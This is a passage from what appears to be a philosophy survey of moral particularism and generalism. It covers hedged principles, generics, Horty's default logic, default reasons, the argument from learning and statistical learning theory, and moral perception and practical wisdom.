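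A critic might ask why the principle isn't just "return things to the people who are entitled to them", which seems to need no hedge. Väyrynen can accept this, since he thinks principles can have exceptions but don't have to. It is harder to say whether entitlement itself has exceptions and, if it does, whether those also have a common basis.

In *Moral Principles as Generics*, Ravi Thakral (2023) compares moral principles to generics, sentences like "tigers are striped". Generics can be true despite exceptions, and they don't indicate how common the exceptions are. Only about 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease, but "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true. "Books are paperbacks" is false, although most books are.

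Thakral thinks that "stealing is wrong" is a generic too. It may be right to steal bread to feed your family, but the principle is still true, and it needs no hidden clause to cover that case. Principles also vary in how easily they allow exceptions. A principle against torturing babies may have none, like the generic "bishops move diagonally" in chess.

The drawback of this view is that principles do little to support verdicts. Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, but we shouldn't conclude from this that Buzzy the mosquito carries it. Inferring from "frogs jump" that Kermit the frog jumps seems more reasonable, but Thakral argues that even here the support comes from what we know about how many frogs jump, not from the generic. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" doesn't by itself justify believing that a particular theft was wrong. It might still help explain why the theft was wrong, and it might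 be useful for teaching children, who master generics before words like "all" and "most".

Thakral concludes that this view of moral reasoning fits well with particularism, but the fit may make little practical difference. Most people who know that stealing is wrong also know that exceptions are fairly rare, and together these give them good evidence that the next theft is wrong.

### The borrowed book as a default theory

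John Horty, a philosopher and logician, has worked out in detail how reasoning with exceptions could follow general rules. In deductive logic, if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. Moral reasoning doesn't seem to work this way. Ben should return the book he borrowed from Clara, but not if she stole it. Horty uses default logic, a 1980 system from computer science in which new information can remove earlier conclusions.

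A default is a rule for drawing a conclusion unless something interferes. Two facts matter in Ben's case:

- *B*: Ben borrowed the book from Clara.
- *S*: Clara stole the book from the library.

Three defaults are enough to handle them:

- *d*₁: If *B*, conclude that Ben should return the book to Clara.
- *d*₂: If *S*, conclude that Ben should take the book to the library.
- *d*₃: If *S*, exclude *d*₁.

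When Ben knows only *B*, only *d*₁ applies, and he concludes that he should return the book to Clara. When he learns *S*, *d*₃ excludes *d*₁, and he concludes from *d*₂ that he should take the book to the library. In Horty's system, a fact is a reason only if it triggers a default that nothing excludes. So *B* is no longer a reason to return the book to Clara, just as Dancy says.

In Ann's case, by contrast, one default supports driving to her brother if she promised to, and another supports stopping if someone is badly hurt. The second has higher priority, so she should stop, but it doesn't exclude the first, and her promise is still a reason to keep driving. The system can therefore represent the difference between a disabled reason and an outweighed one.

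It can also handle disablers of disablers. Suppose Clara has since confessed and bought the book from the library. Call this fact *P*, and add a fourth default:

- *d*₄: If *P*, exclude *d*₂ and *d*₃.

Now nothing excludes *d*₁, so Ben should return the book to Clara after all.

Schroeder points out that Horty's system has room for intensifiers and attenuators too. Schroeder thinks claims about reasons vary with context because they summarize the effects of all the defaults, much as Ross's verdicts summarize all the prima facie duties. This would account for holism, which particularists emphasize but, according to *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), haven't been able to explain.

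So Dancy's distinctions don't prevent rules from describing how reasons work. But this doesn't show that a finite set of defaults covers all of morality. Anyone can write four defaults for Ben's case after deciding what Ben should do. A particularist will ask whether the same defaults give the right answer in cases nobody had in mind when writing them.

Thakral also questions whether people are entitled to reason by default. If a default about stealing implies nothing about how many thefts are wrong, something else has to justify presuming that the next theft is wrong. Thakral suggests that default reasoning may feel natural because of a known bias that leads people from accepting a generic to accepting the matching claim about "all". Particularists can also use this kind of logic. The philosopher Alan Thomas has argued that moral reasoning works in roughly this way and that this leads to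 particularism.

### Cruelty and shoelaces

Particularists have a different problem if they think anything could be a reason. Little once wrote that any feature may matter morally in the right case, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". McKeever and Ridge object that this flattens the moral landscape, because it makes cruelty and shoelace colour reasons of the same kind, which they surely aren't.

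A utilitarian can agree that shoelace colour sometimes matters. If a gang attacks anyone who wears red laces, it may be wrong to lend a stranger a red pair. But then the colour matters only because it leads to injury. McKeever and Ridge take particularism to mean that shoelace colour could matter directly, as cruelty does, and complain that particularists never give an example.

Dancy answers that some reasons, which he calls default reasons, "arrive switched on", while others need the context to switch them on. An act's cruelty counts against it unless something disables that reason, but shoelace colour counts only if something enables it. Dancy's default reasons are facts, whereas Horty's defaults are rules.

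McKeever and Ridge argue that this distinction fails. Every reason needs at least one enabler, because nobody has a reason to do something they can't do. Dancy can set aside enablers that all reasons share, but a worse problem remains. Suppose the pain an act causes counts against it unless the pain is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. We could say that this reason has two disablers, or that it has one enabler, namely that the pain is neither of these things. If both descriptions are correct, any reason that something can disable also needs an enabler, so the only default reasons are the ones that never vary.

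A particularist could reply that the absence of a disabler doesn't explain anything, just as the absence of an earthquake doesn't explain why a house is standing. McKeever and Ridge think that absences can explain, at least in part. If someone is puzzled about why a pain counts against an act, it may help to tell them that the person in pain didn't deserve it. This seems right for some conversations, but it makes explanation depend on what the listener already assumes, and Dancy wanted a distinction between the facts themselves.

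Lance and Little's point about Diplomacy suggests another way to separate cruelty from shoelaces. Perhaps the important reasons are those whose ordinary role we must understand to make sense of the exceptions. Pain seems to fit this account. If pain can ever be a reason *for* punishing someone, we can understand why only if we know that pain is normally something to avoid. But McKeever and Ridge argue that pleasure doesn't fit. A puritan who thinks pleasure never counts in favour of anything could still understand why sadistic pleasure counts against an act.

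McKeever and Ridge accept a more modest idea, that default reasons are just the ones people in a conversation can take for granted. They adapt Hart's example of intelligent creatures with hard shells like crabs. These creatures rarely feel pain except in athletic contests, where it is part of their achievement, so they probably wouldn't take for granted that pain counts against an act. On this view, the moral difference between pain and shoelace colour depends partly on what life happens to be like, and many people will want a deeper difference.

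Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, quotes Alan Thomas's reply that "the normative landscape is flat". Hicks thinks particularists can avoid this conclusion without a theory of default reasons. She describes a minimal particularism, on which there are no true moral principles because any accurate one would have to be infinitely long. But an infinite list can leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out 7. Likewise, infinitely many features could matter morally even if shoelace colour never does, or matters only through its effects, and cruelty could matter directly without always counting the same way.

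This answers the objection, but particularists have to give up the claim that any feature could matter directly. They have to accept that "shoelace colour never matters directly", which looks like a moral generalization. Hicks also accepts that there is no deep difference between causing pain and causing pleasure, since either can count for or against an act, but she says they still play very different roles in human life. Little makes a similar point about teaching people to drive. "Never slam on the brakes" is better advice than "stomp on the gas" because learners will be driving on crowded roads.

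Hicks describes minimal particularism without arguing for it. Someone who doubts that true principles would have to be infinitely long will need another argument, and holism doesn't provide one.

### What hedged principles leave in dispute

Someone who accepts hedged principles agrees with particularists that reasons can vary, that we may never finish listing the exceptions, and that applying a principle takes judgment. Lance and Little even consider themselves particularists.

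Väyrynen and Dancy still disagree about explanation. Väyrynen would say that Ben's borrowing the book matters because of something general about lending, which applies to other borrowers too. Dancy compares moral explanation to telling a story that shows how the features of one case fit together. Väyrynen calls this "impressionistic" and says that particularists have yet to work out a model of explanation that doesn't rely on principles, even hedged ones.

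They also disagree about whether principles help people judge well. Particularists worry that people who rely on principles notice only the features named in their principles. Väyrynen replies that accepting a principle can be more like committing oneself to an ideal, such as fairness, than using a checklist. The ideal can affect what a person notices even if they can't put it into words. This sounds a lot like the moral sensitivity that particularists recommend. But if hedged principles are valuable guides, people who understand why borrowers ought to return things should judge unfamiliar loans more reliably than equally attentive people who don't. A particularist would expect both groups to judge equally well.

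The most important disagreement is about exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. On Väyrynen's view, the cases in which borrowing something gives no reason to return it should have a common explanation, because they all lack whatever makes borrowing matter. A particularist thinks these cases may have nothing in common except that borrowing doesn't count in them. The stolen book seems to favour Väyrynen, since Clara's lack of a right to it easily explains the exception, but it is a very simple case.

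## Whether learning from finitely many cases requires a rule

If the cases in which borrowing doesn't count have nothing else in common, it is hard to see how anyone learns to recognise a new one. Parents and teachers can show a child only a limited number of right and wrong acts, yet most people go on to judge new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could not do this unless right acts shared a pattern.

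### The argument from learning

Their target is shapelessness, the claim that the acts falling under a moral concept share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. The argument goes like this:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across.
3. They could do this only if right acts shared a non-moral pattern, which the learners had picked up.
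4. So right acts share such a pattern, and shapelessness is false.

The third step is the controversial one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out that non-moral information strongly affects verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we hear that someone would have died if the promise had been kept, and we change our minds. Then we learn that breaking it caused many more deaths, and we change back. Someone who judges well seems to respond systematically to the non-moral facts, which is hard to explain if those facts have no pattern. The pattern can be enormously complex, and people who have picked it up may be unable to put it into words.

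Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why particularists seem to need shapelessness. Suppose all right acts, and no wrong ones, maximized happiness. Then "maximizing happiness is right" would be a true principle. So anyone who thinks no principles connect the non-moral with the moral has to deny that all right acts share a non-moral property that wrong acts lack.

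Dancy doesn't define particularism this way. On the 2004 version, sound judgment doesn't depend on principles, and that could still be true if a pattern were discovered. But if step 3 is correct, people who judge well do so because they have picked up the pattern. Their judgment would then depend on something that looks a lot like a principle they can't state.

Wittgenstein's remarks about games offer particularists a way to deny that learning from finitely many cases requires a rule. Chess and tennis both have a winner. Tennis and throwing a ball against a wall both involve a ball. Throwing a ball against a wall and dancing in a ring are both things children do just for fun. Wittgenstein thought that only such overlapping similarities, or "family resemblances", unite games. Perhaps the same is true of right acts.

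Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games would still share a disjunctive property, one stated with "or". Every game in the example has a winner, involves a ball or is just for fun. Wars also have winners, so the real property would have to be more complicated. If moral concepts work like the concept of a game, right acts also have a pattern, though an untidy one.

### Disjunctions that come too cheaply

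Supervenience seems to supply a disjunction like this for free. Let *N*₁ be the complete non-moral description of Ann's stop at the crash, let *N*₂ be the complete description of Ben's taking the stolen book to the library, and so on for every possible right act. Joining the supervenience conditionals together gives:

*Necessarily, for any act x, x is right if and only if x is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …*

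If supervenience holds, this statement is true and has no exceptions, but both sides deny that it is a moral principle. It is presumably infinitely long, and it explains no more than the separate conditionals do.

The long disjunction that supervenience guarantees can't help with the argument from learning either, because there would be one however chaotic morality was. Imagine that someone tosses a coin once for each complete description to settle whether acts of that description are right. Exactly similar acts would still have the same moral status, so supervenience would hold, and a disjunction of the descriptions that came up heads would cover all the right acts. But no number of examples would help anyone guess how the coin had landed for the next description. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a pattern that learners could pick up, and supervenience doesn't guarantee one.

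Tsu makes a related distinction between two disjunctions about games. It is trivial that every game is chess, tennis or one of the other games, and Wittgenstein would have agreed. But it is not trivial that every game has at least one of three particular features, since someone might think of a game that has none of them.

However, Tsu also dismisses some short disjunctions. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu thinks that "being jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a pattern, and that generalists would likewise gain nothing if all wrong acts were either thefts or killings. But if acts were wrong exactly when they were thefts or killings, a child could easily learn this and apply it to every future act, and particularists would have been badly mistaken about how much morality depends on context. The disjunction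 from supervenience is a problem because of its endless irrelevant detail, which a short list doesn't have.

### Other ways to learn a word

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accuses critics of an unsound inference. From the premise that people learn moral concepts from instances, the critics conclude that the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy's alternative, as Tsu reports it, comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take less time to identify a robin as a bird than a penguin. On Rosch's theory, people learn a concept by learning the features of its typical members, and the other members may lack those features. (Dancy has also suggested that neural networks might help explain how people classify cases without principles.)

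Rosch's theory shows that learners don't have to find one feature that every instance shares, but they may still need a pattern. Suppose someone calls an animal a bird if it is similar enough to a robin. Then everything they call a bird is similar enough to a robin by whatever measure they use, and that similarity is a pattern. It may be vague and very hard to state, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith didn't claim that the pattern would be simple.

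Tsu also cites Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for the word "game". This objection doesn't seem decisive, because English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball" and order unfamiliar combinations of adjectives just as confidently, though few could say what the order is. But Tsu is right that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn a pattern that is too complex to state.

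A further objection draws on Horty's work on defaults. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but withdraw the conclusion if they hear that it is a penguin. Tsu argues that a theory about what birds have in common can't explain this inference, because not all birds fly. But knowing what counts as a bird seems different from knowing that birds generally fly, and people could know both. It is also odd for a particularist to rely on defaults, since each default in Ben's case was itself a rule.

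John McDowell's view of moral concepts is a stronger objection to step 3. McDowell argues that there may be no way to group the acts a moral word covers without using moral vocabulary. A person has to see the point of the grouping to apply the word to new acts. Tsu illustrates this with filial piety. An elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and a Chinese observer sees that this is an act of piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common, yet have no idea why anyone calls them pious. The foreigner doesn't share the interests and feelings that make the grouping natural, which Wittgenstein called a "form of life".

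Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that the foreigner has noticed the wrong pattern. Perhaps pious acts are those in which people go to some trouble to please or honour their parents, and a foreigner could learn that. But as Tsu points out, McDowell says only that there *need* be no non-moral pattern, so to defend step 3, Jackson, Pettit and Smith have to show that there must be one.

But moral realists can't simply adopt this reply. On Tsu's version, what a moral word covers depends on how competent users would apply it. The realists who face the reliability challenge think that the basic moral facts don't depend on anyone's responses. For them, a shared form of life could explain why people agree about a new case, but not why they are right.

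Jackson, Pettit and Smith base a second argument on what they consider a platitude, that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in other respects. That is why people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who object to contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles. If right acts were "a mess" at the non-moral level, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

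This claim goes beyond supervenience, which is only about exactly similar acts. It says that roughly similar acts should get the same verdict, and dissimilar acts different verdicts, unless there is a good reason to do otherwise. Tsu replies that nobody can apply this test without a "metric of similarity". Jadeite and nephrite may be alike to a sculptor and quite different to a chemist. Tsu uses the point to defend shapelessness, but it is a difficulty for every theory of learning, because anyone who learns from examples needs some way of telling which differences matter, and the examples alone don't supply it.

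### A hundred labelled cases

Suppose a learner describes acts by two yes-or-no features, whether the act breaks a promise and whether it saves a life. There are four possible cases and 2⁴, or 16, ways to assign "right" or "wrong" to them. If a teacher gives the correct verdicts on three cases, two assignments still fit those verdicts, and they disagree about the fourth.

If a case is described by ten features, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. The number of ways to label each of them right or wrong is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Each case a teacher labels rules out half of the remaining assignments, so after 100 different cases 2⁹²⁴ remain. For any case the teacher hasn't labelled, exactly half of the remaining assignments make it right and half make it wrong. Even if the teacher labels 1,023 of the cases, two assignments remain, and they differ on the last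 case.

Suppose each act has ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 combinations of features, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a verdict of right or wrong to each combination. A learner who treats every assignment as equally likely learns nothing about combinations they haven't seen, no matter how many examples they see. If the ten features are all there is to an act, supervenience doesn't rule out any of these assignments, because each one gives the same verdict to acts that match in all ten.

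A reliable learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some ways of extending its data to new cases over others. "Bias" here doesn't imply unfairness. For example, a learner might consider only assignments in which the verdict depends on at most two of the ten features. Of these 472 assignments, two give every case the same verdict, 20 depend on exactly one feature and 450 depend on exactly two. In some of the 450, the second feature reverses the effect of the first, as a holist would expect.

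Suppose the correct assignment is one of the 472, and the teacher labels 100 cases chosen at random. An assignment that is wrong about more than a tenth of all cases has a chance of less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of fitting all the labels. There are fewer than 472 such assignments, so the chance that any of them fits is below 472 in 38,000, which is just over 1%. The learner can therefore pick any of the 472 that fits the labels and almost certainly be right about at least nine cases in ten, whereas the unbiased learner learned nothing about new cases from the same number of labels.

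Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a general theory of learning from finitely many cases in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. Harman and Kulkarni explain its main ideas for philosophers in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009). In this theory, a rule is anything that assigns a classification to each possible combination of features. A set of rules *shatters* a group of cases if, for every possible way of labeling those cases, at least one rule in the set fits all the labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set is the size of the largest group of cases it shatters.

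For example, one set contains every rule on which a lie is wrong if it does more than a certain amount of harm. One of these rules will fit a single lie whether the teacher calls it right or wrong. But none will fit two lies if the teacher calls the less harmful one wrong and the more harmful one right, so the set's VC dimension is 1. The set of all 2¹⁰²⁴ assignments shatters all 1,024 cases, so its VC dimension is 1,024. The set of 472 can't shatter nine cases, because there are 512 ways to label them and 472 is too few to cover them all, so its VC dimension is at most 8.

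Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) state the main theorem in their review of Harman and Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). If a set of rules has a finite VC dimension, we can calculate how many labelled cases are enough to make it as probable as desired that the rule that best fits them will be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the set. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such number exists. But even the best rule in a set with a low VC dimension may be inaccurate. If the correct verdicts depend on five features, all 472 rules might do badly.

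The theorem also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, doubts that this is often true and recalls an exchange from 1703. Jacob Bernoulli wanted to estimate from past deaths how often a young person will outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases might appear. Shafer adds that the theorem gives interesting guarantees only for samples of "cosmic" size.

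Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, answer that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. Shafer also allows that a learner can do well when the mix of cases changes, if the relation between the features and the labels stays fairly stable. In ethics, supervenience guarantees this stability for complete descriptions of acts, but not for any shorter list of features. If a learner's list includes whether someone borrowed a thing but not whether the lender had stolen it, the learner may judge loans perfectly for years and then make mistakes as soon as thieves start lending. A holist can describe the danger of relying on principles in much the same way.

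### Is a bias a principle?

The inductive bias in the example isn't a principle, though a generalist might say that every inductive bias is one. It requires the verdict to depend on at most two features, but it leaves open which features matter and in which direction. The set of 472 assignments includes the opposite of each one, with right and wrong swapped throughout, so somebody who had only this bias couldn't tell whether to rescue people or torture them.

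Other biases look more like moral views. In the example, someone has already chosen ten features out of everything that might be true of an act. Shafer complains that Harman and Kulkarni say too little about this part of learning. Many learning methods rely on a kernel, a function that measures how alike two examples are, and choosing a kernel means choosing which features to use. Harman and Kulkarni agree that the choice is crucial and call it "much more an art than a science". A learner whose features include cruelty but not shoelace colour is already committed to something like the claim that shoelace colour never matters directly. The minimal particularists Hicks describes could accept that claim, but someone who thinks any feature may matter could not.

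A bias also works only if it suits the subject. If coin tosses settled which acts are right, every bias would be useless. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct that people couldn't learn morality from examples unless there were some order in it. But the order could be quite modest. A learner might give each new act the same verdict as the most similar act it has seen. This will usually work if similar acts usually have the same moral status, and that condition isn't a principle, because it doesn't pick out any features as right-making or wrong-making.

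The rule that a learner ends up with may not be a principle either. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson stress that this kind of learning aims at accurate prediction, not true theories. When data are scarce, Vapnik's methods often favour a simple rule over a more complex one, even if the learner knows that the truth is complex. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also imagine a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. It might predict very well, but it couldn't be used to work out what would happen if the government started washing everyone's clothes. A moral principle has to explain why acts are right or wrong and support claims about what would have been the case if things had been different, but someone could classify acts reliably by a rule that does neither.

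### Judging only the cases at hand

In 2005 Gilbert Harman used learning theory to give particularists a different kind of support, arguing that a person can reasonably accept a moral verdict without first accepting a general principle, even an unconscious one. He based this argument on transduction, Vapnik's name for classifying the new cases at hand from labelled cases without first inferring a rule that covers all cases. A transductive learner also uses information about which new cases have come up, without being told their correct labels.

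Suppose we rate lies by how much harm they do, on a scale from 0 to 10. We know that a lie rated 2 was permissible and that one rated 8 was wrong, and we have to judge four more, rated 3, 4, 5.5 and 9. A simple form of transduction goes like this:

1. Put the labelled and unlabelled lies together, which gives 2, 3, 4, 5.5, 8 and 9.
2. List the ways to divide them that fit the known labels. If every wrong lie does more harm than every permissible one, the division must fall between 2 and 3, between 3 and 4, between 4 and 5.5, or between 5.5 and 8.
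3. Choose the division with the widest gap, which is the one between 5.5 and 8.
4. Label the new lies accordingly, so that those rated 3, 4 and 5.5 are permissible and the one rated 9 is wrong.

An ordinary learner might look only at the two labelled lies, put the boundary halfway between them, at 5, and call the lie rated 5.5 wrong. The transductive learner calls it permissible and never has to decide exactly where the boundary is, since boundaries at 6 and 7 give the same verdicts on all six lies. Vapnik argues that someone with little information shouldn't try to solve a general problem when they only need answers to a few particular ones.

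Harman cited results in which transduction did better than inferring a rule first, especially when there were few labelled cases. It can be reasonable to use a method that is more reliable than the alternatives. Harman saw no reason to treat moral classification differently, and concluded that a moral verdict can be reasonable even if the person hasn't inferred a general principle. He left open whether people actually reason this way, which is a difficult empirical question.

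Harman and Kulkarni later conceded that transduction still involves a partial generalization. In the example, we have in effect accepted that lies rated 5.5 or lower are permissible and that lies rated 8 or higher are wrong. We have no view about a lie rated 6.5, but many generalists who defend hedged principles don't claim to have an answer for every case either. The procedure also needs an inductive bias, since the second step relies on the assumption that more harmful lies are never better than less harmful ones.

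In transduction, the verdict on one case can depend on which other cases are being judged, which is stranger when the cases are moral ones. Suppose that three more lies come up for judgment, rated 6, 6.5 and 7. The widest gap is now between 4 and 5.5, so the lie rated 5.5 is now judged wrong, although nothing about that lie has changed. This doesn't contradict supervenience, because the other lies are only evidence about where the boundary falls and don't make any lie wrong. But it is doubtful that they are good evidence. Gaps are informative when a machine sorts handwritten digits, because writers try to make a 3 look different from an 8, but people who tell lies don't try to make the permissible ones clearly different from the wrong ones.

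In the *Precis*, Harman and Kulkarni suggest that transduction might explain some psychological findings in which people seem inconsistent. Someone who changed their mind about the lie rated 5.5 would look inconsistent. This is a reason to think that people might reason transductively, but a much weaker reason to think that they judge well when they do.

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Harman and Kulkarni wrote that they had come to doubt the 2005 argument. The *Precis* makes the weaker claim that transduction gives "a possible account of a certain sort" of moral particularism.

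### Socrates and the post office

Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, objects that reasoning directly from cases to other cases is nothing new. Mill described it in the nineteenth century, and Russell recommended it in the twentieth. Suppose we know that many people have died and want to know whether Socrates is mortal. Russell thought it foolish to infer first that all men are mortal. If all men are mortal, then Socrates is, but Socrates could be mortal even if someone else isn't, so the conclusion about Socrates is more probable than the generalization.

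Russell's point applies to Ben too. It is more probable that Ben should take this book to the library than that everyone should return every stolen thing to its owner. But this difference in probability doesn't explain why past cases are evidence about Ben's. In most of the 2⁹²⁴ assignments that fit a hundred labelled cases, those cases are a poor guide to the rest. Someone who reasons directly from one case to another still needs a view about which similarities matter.

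Thagard lists some psychological theories on which people judge new cases from earlier ones without rules. They may reason by analogy, or they may store a concept as a collection of examples and compare new things with those. Thagard also includes neural networks that learn from examples. Harman and Kulkarni reply that these aren't clearly free of rules. Once a network's connections stop changing, it always classifies the same features the same way, so it defines a rule. A fixed collection of examples, together with a way of finding the closest one, also defines a rule.

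This reply is correct, but it uses "rule" so broadly that particularists needn't worry much. Anyone who would always give the same verdict on the same facts follows a rule in this sense, including Dancy's good judge, who doesn't consult any principles. The reply is a bigger problem for particularists who say that no finite statement could capture which acts are right. If a finite judge with finite experience got every case right from the case's non-moral features, a complete description of how the judge reached verdicts would be such a statement, though it might be far too long and unilluminating to be a principle. Particularists can also point out that nobody is right about every case, so a description of a real judge would include some mistakes.

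Thagard also argues that reliability is only one aim of reasoning. Someone who has seen many drunk people may correctly classify a staggering stranger as drunk by comparing the stranger with them. Knowing that people who drink a lot lose control of their movements helps explain why the stranger is staggering. Harman and Kulkarni accept that understanding matters, and suggest that a learner's bias could favour rules that provide it. They add that they never meant learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning. So even if transduction gave good verdicts, a generalist could still say that people need principles to understand those verdicts. Thagard also knows of no experimental evidence that people learning a concept take account of which cases they will have to classify, which is the distinctive part of transduction.

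Shafer suggests another way to learn without a lasting rule. In on-line prediction, a forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather from all the past data, then adds the actual weather to the data and works out a new rule for the following day. Shafer asks whether a rule used once and then thrown away is really a rule. Harman and Kulkarni answer that this isn't what they mean by transduction, because a transductive learner never finds out the correct labels of the new cases.

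Shafer's suggestion seems closer to moral experience than transduction does. People often revise their views a little after a hard case, and few wait until they have several lies to consider before judging any of them. But a rule for one day is still a rule in Harman and Kulkarni's sense, and the forecaster needs an inductive bias each time. The forecaster also finds out the next day whether it rained, while nobody tells a moral learner whether Ann was right to stop at the crash. Harman and Kulkarni see the same difficulty in applying learning theory to jurors, because someone would first have to say which past verdicts were correct. They wonder whether experienced judges could do this. In ethics, too, people would have to supply the labels, and a learner who fits those labels perfectly will also learn their mistakes.

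## How someone could know particular verdicts without principles

Nobody can learn from correctly labelled cases unless someone already knows which acts are right. Generalists have a simple account of this knowledge, in which a person knows a principle, observes that an act falls under it, and deduces the verdict. Particularists need a different account, and most of them compare moral knowledge to perception or to a skill. Generalists face part of the problem too, since someone has to judge whether a principle applies. O'Neill (1998) remarks in *Universalism and particularism* that both sides have found it difficult to explain how judgment works.

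### Seeing what a situation calls for

Suppose Ben is teasing Clara at dinner and notices that her smile has become fixed. If he is kind, he will probably change the subject without needing a principle about teasing. John McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of people, and calls it "a sort of perceptual capacity". When a kind person recognizes such a requirement, McDowell counts this as knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell doesn't tend to use the label "particularist". McNaughton takes a similar view to McDowell's, writing that moral knowledge takes "sensitive and detailed examination of each individual case".

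This kind of perception depends on what a person has already learned. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, gives the example of seeing that a little girl is shy, which nobody could do without the concept of shyness. Ben likewise has to know a fair amount about teasing and embarrassment before he can see that he should stop.

McDowell also thinks people expect to find a principle behind verdicts because rational people are consistent, and consistency seems to require following a universal rule that somebody could write down. He calls this assumption a "deep-rooted prejudice about rationality". In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy adds that a concern for consistency can make people judge worse. People sometimes make a plainly unjust decision because they once decided a similar case that way. Dancy calls this "looking away" from the case.

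McKeever and Ridge reply that people who just see what to do may still be following rules. Expert chess players often seem to see the right move without working it out, but McKeever and Ridge argue that even these players follow sophisticated rules. A review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds their reasons convincing. Ben could likewise have absorbed a principle about teasing so thoroughly that he no longer notices using it. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, answers that moral judgment doesn't feel like following rules at all. For example, someone who has promised to meet their wife for dinner never stops to check whether anyone forced them to promise. But people also speak grammatically without stopping to check anything, so how judgment feels isn't much evidence about how it works.

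The comparison with perception has a bigger problem when there is nothing to perceive. Ann can decide tonight what she ought to do if she passes another crash tomorrow. Readers judge characters in novels, and philosophers judge invented cases like the stolen book. Smith uses "presentism" for the idea that someone can know a moral fact only when the case is in front of them, and warns that particularists who keep telling people to look closely can seem committed to it. If Ann pictures tomorrow's crash, the picture contains only what she puts into it, so she can't learn from it the way she learns by looking that a driver is bleeding.

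In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy avoids this problem by treating recognizing reasons as a matter of judgment, not of the senses. Nobody can recognize a reason just by "gazing at it in a receptive frame of mind". Dancy compares moral judgment to judging how similar things are. Suppose two architects have each designed a house and a block of flats, and we want to know whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks. We need to know what the buildings are like, but even listing their similarities isn't enough, because some similarities are more telling than others. Dancy thinks there is no method for answering the question, but that people can still know the answer.

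This version works much better for hypothetical cases, since we could compare four buildings that exist only as drawings. But Smith asks what makes one judgment of similarity more correct than another. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that one thing is objectively more like another if it strikes people that way. If he is right, the comparison is awkward for moral realists, as the appeal to a shared form of life was.

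### Moral knowledge as a skill

Dancy says that a virtuous person brings to a new situation only "a contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". Jay Garfield and David Bakhurst think moral competence grows with practice, as skill at a craft does. In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy says that a person whose moral judgment we can trust gets it right case by case because they have a broad range of sensitivities and don't mistake the relevance of what they notice, and he adds that "that is all there is to say on the matter".

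This account seems too short. It describes what good judges achieve, and a generalist could accept all of it. "Contentless" is also a strange word for the ability, because Dancy's good judge knows a range of differences that an act's cruelty can make. Perhaps Dancy means only that the ability doesn't consist of principles.

Critics of the contentless ability may need one themselves. McKeever and Ridge think that people should revise their principles when new considerations come up. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how people know when to do this. If they just have an ability to tell, it looks as contentless as Dancy's. If they follow higher-level principles, the same question arises about those. Some unexplained judgment may therefore be unavoidable, but this doesn't show that judgment is enough without principles. Similarly, a cook who tastes the soup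 to decide whether to change the recipe still relies on the recipe.

Particularists owe some account of why practice makes people's moral judgments more accurate and not just more confident. They surely don't have to describe what happens in the brain, which is a job for psychologists. We can know that someone is a skilled cyclist without knowing how they balance, because we can see whether they fall off. But moral learners rarely get feedback like that, except from the same judgment they are trying to improve.

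### The argument from practical wisdom

McKeever and Ridge think that generalists can explain something about good judges that particularists can't. A person of practical wisdom is someone who can work out what is right in a wide range of situations, including strange ones. Their argument in *Principled Ethics* goes roughly like this:

1. A practically wise person can reliably judge new situations if they know the non-moral facts.
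2. To do this, they must be sensitive to everything that could matter morally in those situations.
3. No human being could be sensitive to an endless or unmanageably long list of things that could matter.
4. So the list is short enough to manage, and a finite set of principles without open-ended hedges could cover it.
5. The best explanation of the wise person's reliability is that they have internalized these principles.

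McKeever and Ridge think that if practical wisdom is possible, people can and should work towards a full set of principles. They don't claim that anyone has one yet.

Their example is Wanda, a wise person who visits a completely alien culture. They say she could tell which of its practices were wrong if she learned all the non-moral facts about it. This would make sense if she already knew everything that can matter morally. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, calls this the checklist model. On this model, a wise person judging the case of Ben's book would run through a list of possible reasons and find that Ben borrowed the book, then run through a list of possible disablers and find that Clara stole it. After checking for anything that makes the remaining reasons stronger or weaker, they would deduce the verdict from a principle about how those reasons balance.

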